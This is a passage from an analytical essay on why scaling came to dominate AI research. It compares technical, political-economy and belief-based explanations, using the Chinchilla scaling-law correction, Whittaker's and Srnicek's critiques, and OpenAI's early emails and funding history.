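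In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurement in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analysed the results in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
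2. They fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so each level gave a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted one equation to all the runs.

The equation was

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the floor, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text. When compute is fixed, N times D is fixed too, and the total is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute.

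The three analyses put the exponent for model size at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below 0.73. The practical rule was to increase model size and text in equal proportion, so that 100 times the compute would be used to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). It beat Gopher on most tasks, as well as GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

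Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the first fit to the learning rate, which sets how much the computer adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually until the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same 250,000-step schedule for most of their runs and taken losses from partway through to represent shorter training. A model taken from partway through a long schedule is worse than one trained for the same number of steps on a schedule planned to end there, so the method made short training look less useful than it was. Kaplan and colleagues had checked whether the schedule mattered and found that it hardly did once models had stopped improving, but under their own rule developers would stop training well before that point.

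Later work found a different main cause. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding table out of their parameter counts because the curves looked cleaner without it. This table holds a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In one of their smallest models, with 2 layers and lists of 128 numbers, the table has about 6.4 million entries, compared with 0.4 million parameters in the rest of the network. In a model with 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers, the table is about 5% of the total. As models get larger, the part they counted therefore grows by a larger factor than the whole model, which makes the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to this omission, combined with the small size of their models.

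Tomer Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, reproduced the original result and then corrected its errors one at a time. The original study had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, had used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and had not adjusted its training settings for model size. With these errors fixed, Porian and colleagues got Hoffmann's answer, even without the careful schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right rule but seem to have been largely wrong about why the original result differed from theirs. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues also found errors in the third of Hoffmann's analyses. They reconstructed the data from a published graph and showed that the analysis fitted it poorly and gave a margin of error far too small for the number of runs. Their corrected fit agrees better with the other two analyses.

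This episode is the most convincing case for the technical-evolution account. A rival laboratory found a costly error, tested the new rule against the old one with a full-sized model, and changed how developers work. Outsiders with much less compute then checked the details. But every model in the dispute was a language model, so the experiments settled only how to divide a budget between size and data. They did not test whether to spend it on something else.

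### The scaling hypothesis as a forecast

Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* set out a hypothesis that went well beyond the curves. It holds that general intelligence needs only simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied enough experience on a large enough scale. Branwen had come to take this idea seriously because of GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had designed it to. He had expected the gains to level off by about 100 billion parameters, but they hadn't. He forecast that models 100 to 1,000 times larger would be affordable and worth building.

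Branwen was right on the technical side. Developers have since trained language models with more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, and the models have kept improving. His prediction is better evidence than Sutton's cases because he made it before the outcome was known. The essay is an imperfect record of that prediction, since he has edited it over the years and it now links to much later work.

Branwen's forecasts about people were worse. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals hurried to follow. He later called the prediction about public access his most important wrong prediction.

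Both mistakes bear on the fourth premise, that researchers and funders follow results. OpenAI published GPT-3's results in May 2020, and by Branwen's account most readers found the paper disappointing. Opinion turned within about six months, after people had tried the model, and the largest companies reorganised only after ChatGPT became popular. A supporter can reasonably reply that popularity is a result too, but "results" then includes commercial demand as well as test scores, and commercial demand is also part of the political-economy account. The premise also can't explain who paid for GPT-3 before there were any results to follow.

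### Many laboratories, one method

Supporters of the technical account point out that organisations with different owners and aims mostly chose scaling. If it had won only because it suited a particular kind of owner, the others should have chosen something else. Baidu was measuring power laws in 2017, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, followed in 2020. By May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one to the public, and DeepMind and Google Brain, then separate laboratories under the same parent company, had made scaling a priority. Laboratories in China and some publicly funded projects also trained large language models. These organisations had different sources of income and answered to different governments but, on this argument, they shared the evidence that larger models work better.

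The laboratories read each other's papers and hired each other's staff, so they did not reach their conclusions independently, and this weakens the argument. The two best-known early measurements, by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu and Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, came from overlapping groups of people. Heewoo Jun co-wrote both the Baidu study and OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling in images and video. Dario Amodei, who guided the Kaplan project, had earlier worked at Baidu on Deep Speech 2, one of the speech systems that Hestness and colleagues measured.

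Competition also made the laboratories more alike. Before ChatGPT, DeepMind had been working on Gato, a single model that played games, controlled a robot arm and captioned pictures. According to Branwen, ChatGPT's success led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to merge DeepMind with Google Brain and have them build a rival language model, Gemini, which ended the Gato research. Google's and OpenAI's choices therefore shouldn't be counted as independent evidence in favor of large language models, because Google was reacting to OpenAI.

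Defenders can reasonably reply that imitation can explain why a laboratory tries a method but can't make the method work. Each company that copied GPT-3 spent its own money and measured its own models' losses, so it would soon have noticed if its larger models were no better than its small ones. Even laboratories that were copying each other sometimes disagreed, as DeepMind did with OpenAI over how much text to use in training, and experiments settled the matter. The copies therefore replicate the finding that larger models perform better. They are much weaker evidence that scaling was the best use of the money, because training a larger model doesn't show what the same researchers and chips would have achieved with a different approach.

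## The political-economy account: scaling won because it suited capital and power

The political-economy account is about who decided to put so many researchers and chips into larger models and what they stood to gain. Its supporters agree that ownership mattered, but they propose at least four different causes, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Version | Proposed mechanism | What would count against it |
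|---|---|---|
| Assets | Firms that already held data and data centres backed the method that made those assets decisive | The firms with the most data and machines were slow to back it |
| Competition | Each firm enlarges its models for fear of losing customers or investors to rivals | Firms without serious rivals enlarged their models just as fast |
| Networks | Investors, suppliers and governments commit so much to a shared plan that leaving it becomes expensive | Investors left quickly and cheaply when results disappointed them |
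| Design | Engineers build systems to fit a particular economic order | Engineers in very different economic orders built the same systems for the same reasons |

### Firms that already had the data and the machines

Meredith Whittaker has done the most to develop the assets version. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she attributes the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to data and compute "that reside in the hands of a few large tech corporations", not to fundamental breakthroughs in technique. She argues that because AI research needs these resources, the firms can influence both the direction of the technology and the universities that study it, much as the US military influenced science during the Cold War.

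Whittaker begins her history in the 1990s. In her prize speech, quoted at length in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker’s speech on winning the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she said that the Clinton administration put no limits on commercial surveillance and endorsed advertising as the internet's business model. Advertising gave companies a reason to collect personal data and to build the machines to process it. Then, in 2012, researchers showed that techniques from the late 1980s worked far better with large amounts of data and compute, which these companies had.

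The media scholars Luitse and Denkena extended the argument to language models in a 2021 article, "The Great Transformer". They argued that the Transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, started a race to build bigger models and widened the gap between organisations with large-scale computing power and those without it. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence, so other organisations came to depend on a model they could not afford to build.

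Written out, the assets version has five premises:

1. The techniques behind the advances were old, and the new ingredients were data and compute.
2. A few firms controlled those ingredients before the method succeeded.
3. These firms backed the method because it made what they owned more valuable.
4. Other researchers followed because they depended on the firms' money and machines.
5. Under different owners, much less of the field's effort would have gone into scaling.

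New techniques that brought large gains on the same data and hardware would count against the claim that the techniques were old, and there have been some. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) notes that many other innovations contributed to the breakthrough in computer vision between 2010 and 2012, and the Transformer later did better than the older LSTM on long passages. Whittaker grants that new architectures have appeared, but says that data and compute still determine who "wins". That may be true of companies that all use the same method, but it doesn't show that data and compute determined which method won. Sutton and Hinton also think that compute mattered more than new ideas, so this premise can't decide between the technical and political-economy accounts.

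Whether a few firms controlled the ingredients depends on the ingredient and the date. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that Whittaker co-founded, points out that machine learning rewards companies with plenty of data, compute, skilled staff and users, which the large technology firms had spent decades acquiring. But the data that mattered in 2012 came from a university. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind ImageNet, pursued the project for more than two years despite negative feedback and a strained research budget. A university could also afford the two graphics chips used for AlexNet. *Ten Hard Problems* says the internet made data much cheaper to collect and label, and computation became cheaper too. On that reading, the ingredients were becoming available to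 everyone. Whittaker could reply that advertising paid for much of the web on which people posted their photographs and text. But then advertising helped anyone who collected that material, including Li, and gave advertising firms no special advantage.

The premise is more convincing for compute, and has become more so over time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) reports that moving neural networks onto graphics chips made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. After that, much of the growth in compute came from running more machines for longer. A university can buy a few graphics chips, but not enough to fill a data centre. Toni Čerkez's *AI interregnum*, a review of Nick Srnicek's book *Silicon Empires* (2026), reports that Nvidia has had up to 92% of the market for graphics processors, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google together have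 about 64% of the cloud market. So concentrated compute can't explain why scaling began, but it may explain who could take part later.

Evidence about motive is the hardest to find. A historian would want budgets, internal messages and interviews with the people who made the decisions, like those Noble obtained from GE's engineers. Without these, one indirect test is to look at who moved first. Google had invented the Transformer and owned an enormous network of data centres, yet it was OpenAI, with no cloud business and no large store of user data, that trained GPT-3. *The steep cost of capture* (2025), a blog post that shares its title with Whittaker's essay, makes a similar objection, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all built leading models without decades of proprietary data.

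Whittaker's supporters can answer that the newcomers got the assets they lacked from the large firms. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines, and two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023 came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *AI interregnum*. This is good evidence that the newcomers weren't independent of the large firms, but it doesn't explain why the firm with the best assets was slower than one that relied on another firm's. The journalist Karen Hao emphasizes the convictions of OpenAI's leaders, and her account fits that timing better.

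According to the same blog post, Whittaker argues that other researchers followed because academics who work on large models need donated data and cloud computing. In her account, a successful career therefore requires close ties to industry, and the donors prefer researchers who praise the technology. Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* says her essay also criticises a US government commission, "populated by tech executives", that called for "democratizing" access to AI research. In the blogger's summary, most of the public money for such projects ends up with large technology firms.

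This premise would be doubtful if researchers with their own money and machines had made the same choice. It is also separate from the essay's other main concern, the treatment of critics. A company could silence people who study the harms of large models and still be right that large models perform best. Evidence that firms punished whistleblowers therefore supports the claim that they captured the study of AI's effects, but only indirectly supports the claim that they captured the choice of method. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) attributes the "scaling monoculture" to outside interests, but also to the conservatism of benchmarking, which could narrow the field regardless of who owned the machines.

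The rest of the argument depends on the claim about different owners, which is a counterfactual. Rival methods that received comparable funding and still failed would count against it. The history of neural networks also casts some doubt on it, because they had very little funding for decades and still won when the hardware improved. But neural networks are the one method that succeeded, and nobody knows how many others would have done as well with continued funding.

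### Competition for profit

Firms might keep enlarging their models even if they would all prefer to stop, because each fears what will happen if its rivals continue alone. In a recent book, Srnicek tries to explain the AI industry by this kind of pressure. He divides the industry into four layers: hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. A few companies dominate the first two, but as many as 96 organisations released models in 2023, and applications are more competitive still. Training is expensive (Google's Gemini 1.0 cost $200 million), while developers keep undercutting each other on price. *AI interregnum* describes the result as an industry with major investments and little profit.

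Srnicek describes several strategies that firms follow under this pressure. According to a reviewer's summary in Public Seminar, Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy, renting machines to as many users as possible. OpenAI follows a frontier strategy, attracting users with the most advanced general-purpose models. Google follows a conglomerate strategy, adapting AI tools to particular industries. Most companies mix these strategies.

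Cloud companies and frontier companies both have reason to welcome methods that need a lot of compute. A cloud company makes money from these methods even if the customer's model turns out to be mediocre, but a frontier company has to care whether the extra compute improves its own model, which has to outperform its competitors' models.

The firms also want different things from government. Nvidia favours open trade because it wants to sell hardware around the world, while startups such as OpenAI want to restrict foreign access to that hardware. Srnicek attributes the Trump administration's shifts on chip exports to China to this conflict. If he is right, "capital" has no single preference that could explain the direction of research.

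A firm with a smaller model loses out to competitors only if customers can tell that larger models are better, or if investors believe that they are. If customers can tell, the competition version includes the technical account's main claim and adds a reason to act on it quickly. If investors merely believe it, their belief explains much of the scaling. In both cases, competition explains well why firms kept enlarging networks after one had started, but it doesn't explain why neural networks beat other methods in the first place.

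China offers a partial check on this account. Srnicek notes that its government puts more emphasis on spreading AI through industry than on building the most advanced models, and he attributes this to a shortage of advanced chips rather than to ideology. If he is right, competition leads firms to scale only where they can get the hardware, and firms that can't get it seek an advantage in other ways.

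### Networks that make one future hard to refuse

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) look beyond the companies to the investors, suppliers and officials around them. They call the enterprise the Project of AI and the people who put it together "AI brokers". Their main idea comes from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. Castells argued that the greatest power in an information society belongs to people who can assemble networks of contacts, money and technology and draw others into them.

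The mechanism they describe runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2022, technology investors have plenty of cash, but their hopes for cryptocurrency and the metaverse have failed. ChatGPT gives them a new opening.
2. Company leaders describe powerful AI as inevitable, which makes a risky investment look like a necessary one.
3. Companies invest in each other and trade in chips and access to data centres, so each comes to depend on the others' success.
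4. Governments add their support, partly because they fear losing a race with a rival power.
5. AI becomes "too big to fail", even though individual companies may come and go.

This is a form of path dependence, since each commitment makes the next one harder to refuse. It plausibly explains why spending continued, but the events it describes begin a decade after AlexNet and two years after GPT-3, too late to explain how scaling began. It also concerns commitment to AI in general. Vertesi and colleagues do not compare large models with other ways of building AI, and the same network could have formed around any technology that needed a lot of money.

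Many of the same investors had just backed cryptocurrency and the metaverse, with similar promises about the future, and by Vertesi and colleagues' account both efforts failed. Money, connections and talk of inevitability were therefore not enough. This leaves a harder problem for the network account, which in Ylikoski's terms has to explain why the network held together around ChatGPT rather than around the metaverse. An obvious difference is that far more people found ChatGPT useful, which gives the technical account a simple answer. A defender of the network account could point to other differences, such as governments' interest in AI, but that account still needs an answer of its own.

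In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that challenged American companies' assumption that AI had to be expensive. Vertesi and colleagues say that many American firms responded by trying to shut DeepSeek out. This episode might serve as a test of the political-economy account. The response is evidence that the firms were protecting their position, but it is weaker evidence about why they pursued scaling. A cheaper method also lets a developer get more out of the same machines, so the technical and political-economy accounts both imply that large firms would keep building.

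### Technologies that fit an economy

The design version makes a stronger claim, that an economic order can shape the technology itself. Kean Birch approaches this claim by adapting Winner's question about politics in *Do artefacts have political economy?* (2024), which distinguishes technologies designed to lock a society into a particular economic order from technologies that are only compatible with one. Compatibility is strong if the economic order is inherent in the technology and weak if the technology merely fits that order. Birch developed the idea in a journal article, *Do Artifacts Have Political Economy?* (2025).

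Birch gives advertising technology as an example of strong compatibility and AI as an example of weak compatibility, so his claim about AI is modest. Almost anything that survives in a market economy must be compatible with it. Companies sold symbolic AI programs in the 1980s, so those programs were compatible too. Compatibility therefore can't explain why large networks replaced them.

Birch illustrates deliberate design with Winner's story of Robert Moses, the New York planner whose low bridges supposedly kept poor and Black residents away from Long Island's beaches. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) argues that the story is untrue and that scholars kept repeating it because it illustrated the theory so well. That is a good reason to ask for evidence from the designers. For scaling, such evidence might be a record showing that engineers rejected a working small model because it would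 bring in less cloud revenue. Google's engineers did design the Transformer to run on many processors at once, but engineers would want that regardless of cloud revenue because it makes training faster.

Pasquinelli and colleagues make a different argument about design, which starts from work. They revive the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage's idea that dividing a job into simple tasks suggests a machine to do them. Babbage based his calculating engines on a French project that had divided the calculation of logarithms among many people. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early neural network. On this account, he was automating statistical tools from psychometrics, the field that produced intelligence tests. Today's models similarly imitate work and culture that people have recorded.

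This helps explain what AI systems automate and why they need so much human data, but it explains less about their size. The Perceptron was tiny, and neural networks with the same origins performed worse than other methods for decades, so their shared origins can't explain why the later ones succeeded.

### Benefit and cause

All four versions face the objection that a practice's benefits need not explain its adoption. Scaling clearly benefited large firms, but any expensive method that worked would have done so, whatever the reasons for adopting it. Elster would ask for a causal loop in which scaling benefited these firms and that benefit in turn caused scaling to continue.

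The two accounts are hard to distinguish in practice because they predict much the same behaviour. A firm would have bought chips and trained larger models whether it cared only about results or only about shutting out competitors. At McCormick's factory, the wish for control is easy to see because the new moulding machines made worse castings at a higher cost. In AI, the method that suited large firms also had the best test scores, so their choice doesn't show which reason mattered.

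One reply is that executives knew about the benefit and pursued it, which would be an ordinary explanation by motive that needs no hidden loop. Vertesi and colleagues give a possible example. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would issue a limited number of licences to AI developers, a request they compare to railway owners helping to write laws that favoured established companies. But Congress has not created the agency, and Altman later went along with President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI. The request is also poor evidence about why OpenAI chose scaling, because the company had committed to large models years earlier. A company may want to protect a lead it gained for other reasons.

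A better reply is that performance left a lot undecided, including how much each improvement was worth. A company that expects to dominate its market will pay more for a slightly better model than one that expects to share it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues along these lines that AI companies' seemingly irrational spending makes more sense if a handful of firms are in a position to capture the market. On this account, interests explain how much firms spent, and test results explain what they spent it on. The claim is testable because it implies that firms with better prospects of dominating a market should spend more on the same expected improvement.

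### Which came first

The other major objection is that cause and effect may run the other way. Neural networks may have succeeded first, which made compute valuable and gave power to the people who could supply or buy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers use so much compute because investment in it has reliably made systems more capable, not for "frivolous reasons". *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) treats the growing presence of large technology firms at research conferences as an effect of the rise of deep learning.

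Nvidia and OpenAI fit this order well. Nvidia mainly supplied video game players before neural networks needed its chips, and OpenAI did not exist in 2012. Both owe their power in AI to scaling, so that power can't explain why scaling began. Whittaker's own chronology also puts the result first. In the interview *The AI series AI and Surveillance Capitalism Studio B Unscripted* (2024), she said that researchers showed in 2012 what old techniques could do with enough data and compute, and she then described a recognition of what this made possible.

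Google, Amazon and Microsoft fit the reversed order less well. They were already rich before 2012 from businesses that owed little to large neural networks, and scaling gave them a new use for that wealth. Some of the relevant power therefore came before scaling and some came after, a distinction that is lost when an argument refers only to "big tech" or "capital".

Supporters of the political-economy account can drop the claim that scaling began because it suited capital and power, and still keep most of their argument. University researchers may have started scaling because it worked, on hardware they could afford, while the interests of large firms explain why it continued and grew so large. This version fits the history of compute. It also allows technical success and investment to reinforce each other, since good results attracted money, which paid for larger models, which produced more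 good results.

This concession leaves the technical account to explain why neural networks beat other methods. That account also offers an explanation for the later period, which is that larger models kept getting better. Showing that interests made a difference requires a case in which they changed and the technical evidence did not. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is close to such a case. Kaplan and colleagues had published their curves almost three years earlier, but Google reorganised its laboratories around language models only after a rival threatened its business. The timing suggests that competition was the trigger. But ChatGPT's popularity also gave Google new information about what customers wanted, so the case does not isolate the effect of competition.

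### Technical detail as a distraction

Vertesi and colleagues make a further claim that could make the political-economy account impossible to test with technical evidence. They describe five "decoys", debates that seem to challenge the industry but help it. These debates are about what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, whether it is safe and how to regulate it. Vertesi and colleagues say that while critics argue about these things, the brokers go on making deals, and the arguments add to AI's importance. For example, in 2023 many academics and charities had to present their work as a contribution to AI, or a criticism of it, to get funding. boyd (2026) writes in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* that "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances".

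This is reasonable advice about accountability. A regulator could make a chatbot less biased without finding out who owns the data centre it runs on, or who would lose money if it closed. Vertesi and colleagues say they don't want to denigrate work on AI's harms, and they are right that attention is limited. But whether technical debates draw attention away from ownership is an empirical question, and their own examples include some evidence against it. Work on the AI Act, which regulates AI products, did not stop the European Union from also passing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant companies as "gatekeepers".

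The advice is a poor rule for explaining why scaling won. Whether larger models perform better, and whether a smaller one would have done as well, are technical questions, and the answers could show that the political-economy account is wrong. If its supporters dismiss those answers as decoys, no technical finding can refute it. Vertesi and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that companies change their models along with their economic arrangements, even when the changes appear to respond to benchmarks. They also say the industry can absorb challenges from outsiders, such as open-source models. If the theory counts as confirmed whether a challenger succeeds or is absorbed, it has the flaw Elster warned about.

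They also rely on technical judgements. They write that AI has become an occasion for social change, but not because the technology is "producing unprecedented outcomes", and they refer to "an effective chatbot or sloppy video generator". These claims about what AI can do are hard to reconcile with the original mathematics that AI systems were doing by late 2026. A reader who had set aside capabilities as a distraction could not notice the mistake.

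Companies have an incentive to exaggerate their results, so the results need checking, as outsiders did with Hoffmann's equation for dividing compute between model size and data. The political-economy account depends on such checks as much as the technical account does, because the larger the scaling exponent, the more a firm with a data centre gains over a university from the same advantage in compute. Only technical work can establish how large the exponent is.

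## Belief as a cause: OpenAI's bet on size

Firms with the same interests can still make different bets, because their leaders expect different things to work. Belief is a separate cause from interest if the same leaders, with the same money and incentives but different beliefs, would have built something else. Karen Hao makes the best-known case for belief as a cause in *Empire of AI* (2025), where she argues that OpenAI's "billionaire origins, unique ideological bent" and Sam Altman's drive, contacts and fundraising talent allowed one vision of AI to take over. She writes that everything the company did was "the opposite of inevitable".

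Altman's remark about a "religious" level of belief supports her less than it seems to, because he meant something fairly narrow by it. In *How To Build The Future* (2024), an interview with Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, he said the founders were already sure that neural networks improved as they grew, but took it on faith that the improvement would continue. They learned how predictable it was only a few years later. This account may be too tidy, since Altman was looking back nine years on a bet that had succeeded.

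### Testing the story step by step

Process tracing is a method from political science for testing a causal story about a single case. The researcher divides the story into steps, works out what evidence each step should have left, and looks for it in records from the time. Evidence supports the story more strongly the more surprising it would be if the story were false. A story fails a "hoop test" if evidence it requires is missing, and passes a "smoking gun" test if the researcher finds evidence that hardly any other story could explain. Failing a smoking gun test weakens the story only slightly, because people seldom write down their reasons clearly enough to leave such evidence.

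If belief in scaling drove OpenAI's decisions, early private documents must show the founders treating computing power as the key to progress. A memo committing large sums to bigger models while the firm's own results were poor would be very strong evidence for this explanation. If results drove the decisions, each jump in spending should follow a result that the decision-makers mention. If commercial interest drove them, the documents should link model size to profit or market control.

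Many of the public records come from a legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and later sued. OpenAI (2024) published a selection of emails to show that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, so it had a motive to leave out other emails. Some of the senders were also asking Musk for money. Still, the senders wrote before anyone knew how the bet would turn out, which makes their emails better evidence than interviews from 2024.

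### From key ideas to large clusters, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it later defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said donors had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. It pointed to deep learning's success with images, translation and speech, but didn't mention size.

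Two months later Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that computers might also be too slow, but "we can't tell". He thought large clusters of machines were well worth having, but that they played "a less important role" than ideas from top people. OpenAI's later history of its own structure (2024) describes its early thinking the same way.

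So the claim that a belief in size guided OpenAI from the start fails the hoop test. Altman remembers a flip chart from the early days with a plan for "a big unsupervised model", one that learns from unlabelled data. That is compatible with Sutskever's email, because people can plan a large model without thinking that size is the main obstacle. Altman also wrote, in a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, that the founders "did not really know how AGI was going to get built".

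By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not make a single large one faster, so a university could compete with Google. Now hundreds of chips could work on one experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle. In OpenAI's own work, a program it was training to play the video game Dota 2 played better when it added machines. In July Sutskever cited more evidence from rivals, including a Facebook paper that showed how to train an image network on 256 graphics chips almost 256 times as fast as on one.

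He then asked for more hardware. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and wanted 5,000, which he expected to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. By his estimate, Google Brain had about 100,000. He also wrote that there was "reason to believe" AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware, but he didn't explain how he got that figure.

The request for 5,000 chips was based on results, as the technical account would predict. The $10 billion estimate went far beyond those results, and so did Sutskever's forecast that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, which was wrong. Still, he did not think compute was enough. He listed several missing ideas and expected researchers to find them once experiments ran fast enough.

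OpenAI also believed in compute before it believed in language models. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that the company needed custom chips, a massive data centre and the best software team. The "credible path" for the software was self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other, as in Dota and Go. According to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), an interview with another investor, OpenAI's work on language models began with one person who "got excited" about them, and then a team. A general faith in size can't explain why text prediction eventually received most of the compute, rather than video games or robot hands, and results explain that better.

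### Money before the curve, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), its first public argument about scale, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated four- to fivefold.

These figures measure how much compute laboratories used, not how much progress it produced. OpenAI acknowledged that important breakthroughs still happened with modest compute, including the original Transformer, which needed only about 15 times as much as AlexNet. Brockman nevertheless used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the AI Impacts blog, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.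 For example, if six years of progress had required 300,000 times the compute, progress might slow sharply once the money ran out. The conclusion readers drew from the trend depended on what they already believed.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit. In the announcement, which linked to the 2018 analysis, OpenAI said it had decided to scale "much faster than we'd planned" and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Despite the $1 billion pledge, it had received only $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. It now estimated building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

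The new arm raised a little over $100 million, and in July Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. By then OpenAI had evidence from Dota and GPT-2. GPT-2, announced in February, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. Baidu's power laws had been public since 2017. But OpenAI did not publish its own scaling laws for language, in the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, until January 2020, six months after Microsoft's commitment.

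This order fits MacKenzie's reading of the paper as a check on a belief the firm already held, but it isn't conclusive. Researchers see their results before they publish them, and Microsoft may also have seen some before publication. A researcher tracing the process would want the dates of the first internal curves and the material OpenAI showed to Microsoft.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Of all the steps, this one had the best evidence at the time, because OpenAI now had its fitted curves. But GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model used to fit them, so building it still required trusting that the trend would hold at that size. A cautious firm with the same curves might have tried a tenfold increase first.

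### Profit and rivalry in the same documents

The record also contains evidence of financial self-interest. Fortune (2026) quotes Brockman's private notes, which emerged from Musk's lawsuit. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and a few weeks later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In an email to Musk and Altman that September, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return "drive our decisions". They also offered to give up their equity if that would keep Musk on board.

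Those decisions were about who would own and control the new company. None of these passages gives profit as a reason for building larger models. Sutskever made the technical case for bigger experiments on 12 June 2017, a month before the earliest published message that summer about leaving the non-profit form. The simplest reading is that a belief about compute created a need for capital, which led to a for-profit company that gave its founders and investors a stake in continuing. Altman told Sequoia that by the time of GPT-3, OpenAI needed a business that could pay for the next model.

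The emails also show fear of rivals. Sutskever counted other laboratories' chips and wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically, and told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Such fear gives a firm a reason to spend only if its leaders already think that compute decides who wins. In 2016 Sutskever had believed that ideas mattered more, and Musk's warning would have made little sense to someone who still held that view.

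### Hao's evidence and her reviewers

Beyond these emails, Hao drew on interviews with more than 260 people, according to Big Think. Andrew Deck (2025) reports in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that more than 90 of them were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and that she also had company memos and messages from its internal chat. OpenAI withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its offices. Hao's sources are strong evidence of what people inside the company said and did, but weaker evidence of what other companies would have done without OpenAI, which is also part of her claim.

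She does not treat OpenAI's ideology as a single belief. In an interview that Brodsky describes in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, she presents Sutskever as an absolutist who thought a large enough network with enough data would become humanlike, Altman as an entrepreneur who saw scaling as the fastest path to dominance, and Brockman as the engineer who made it happen. In this account, only Sutskever's reason for scaling is clearly a belief about intelligence. Altman's reason combines a belief with an interest, and someone could share that reason without caring about AGI.

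Hao goes further in an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled, saying that people's beliefs "become molded by what they need to accumulate more power and wealth". She had met employees who joined for the salary and later became sincere believers. If most believers came to their views this way, their ideology grew out of interest and is not an independent cause. This explanation may well fit people who joined a successful company. It is harder to apply to Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet years before OpenAI existed and had seen a larger network win. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* (2025), Hao says it is "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes in AGI or finds the belief politically useful. If she can't tell after so many interviews, more interviews are unlikely to separate belief from interest in his case.

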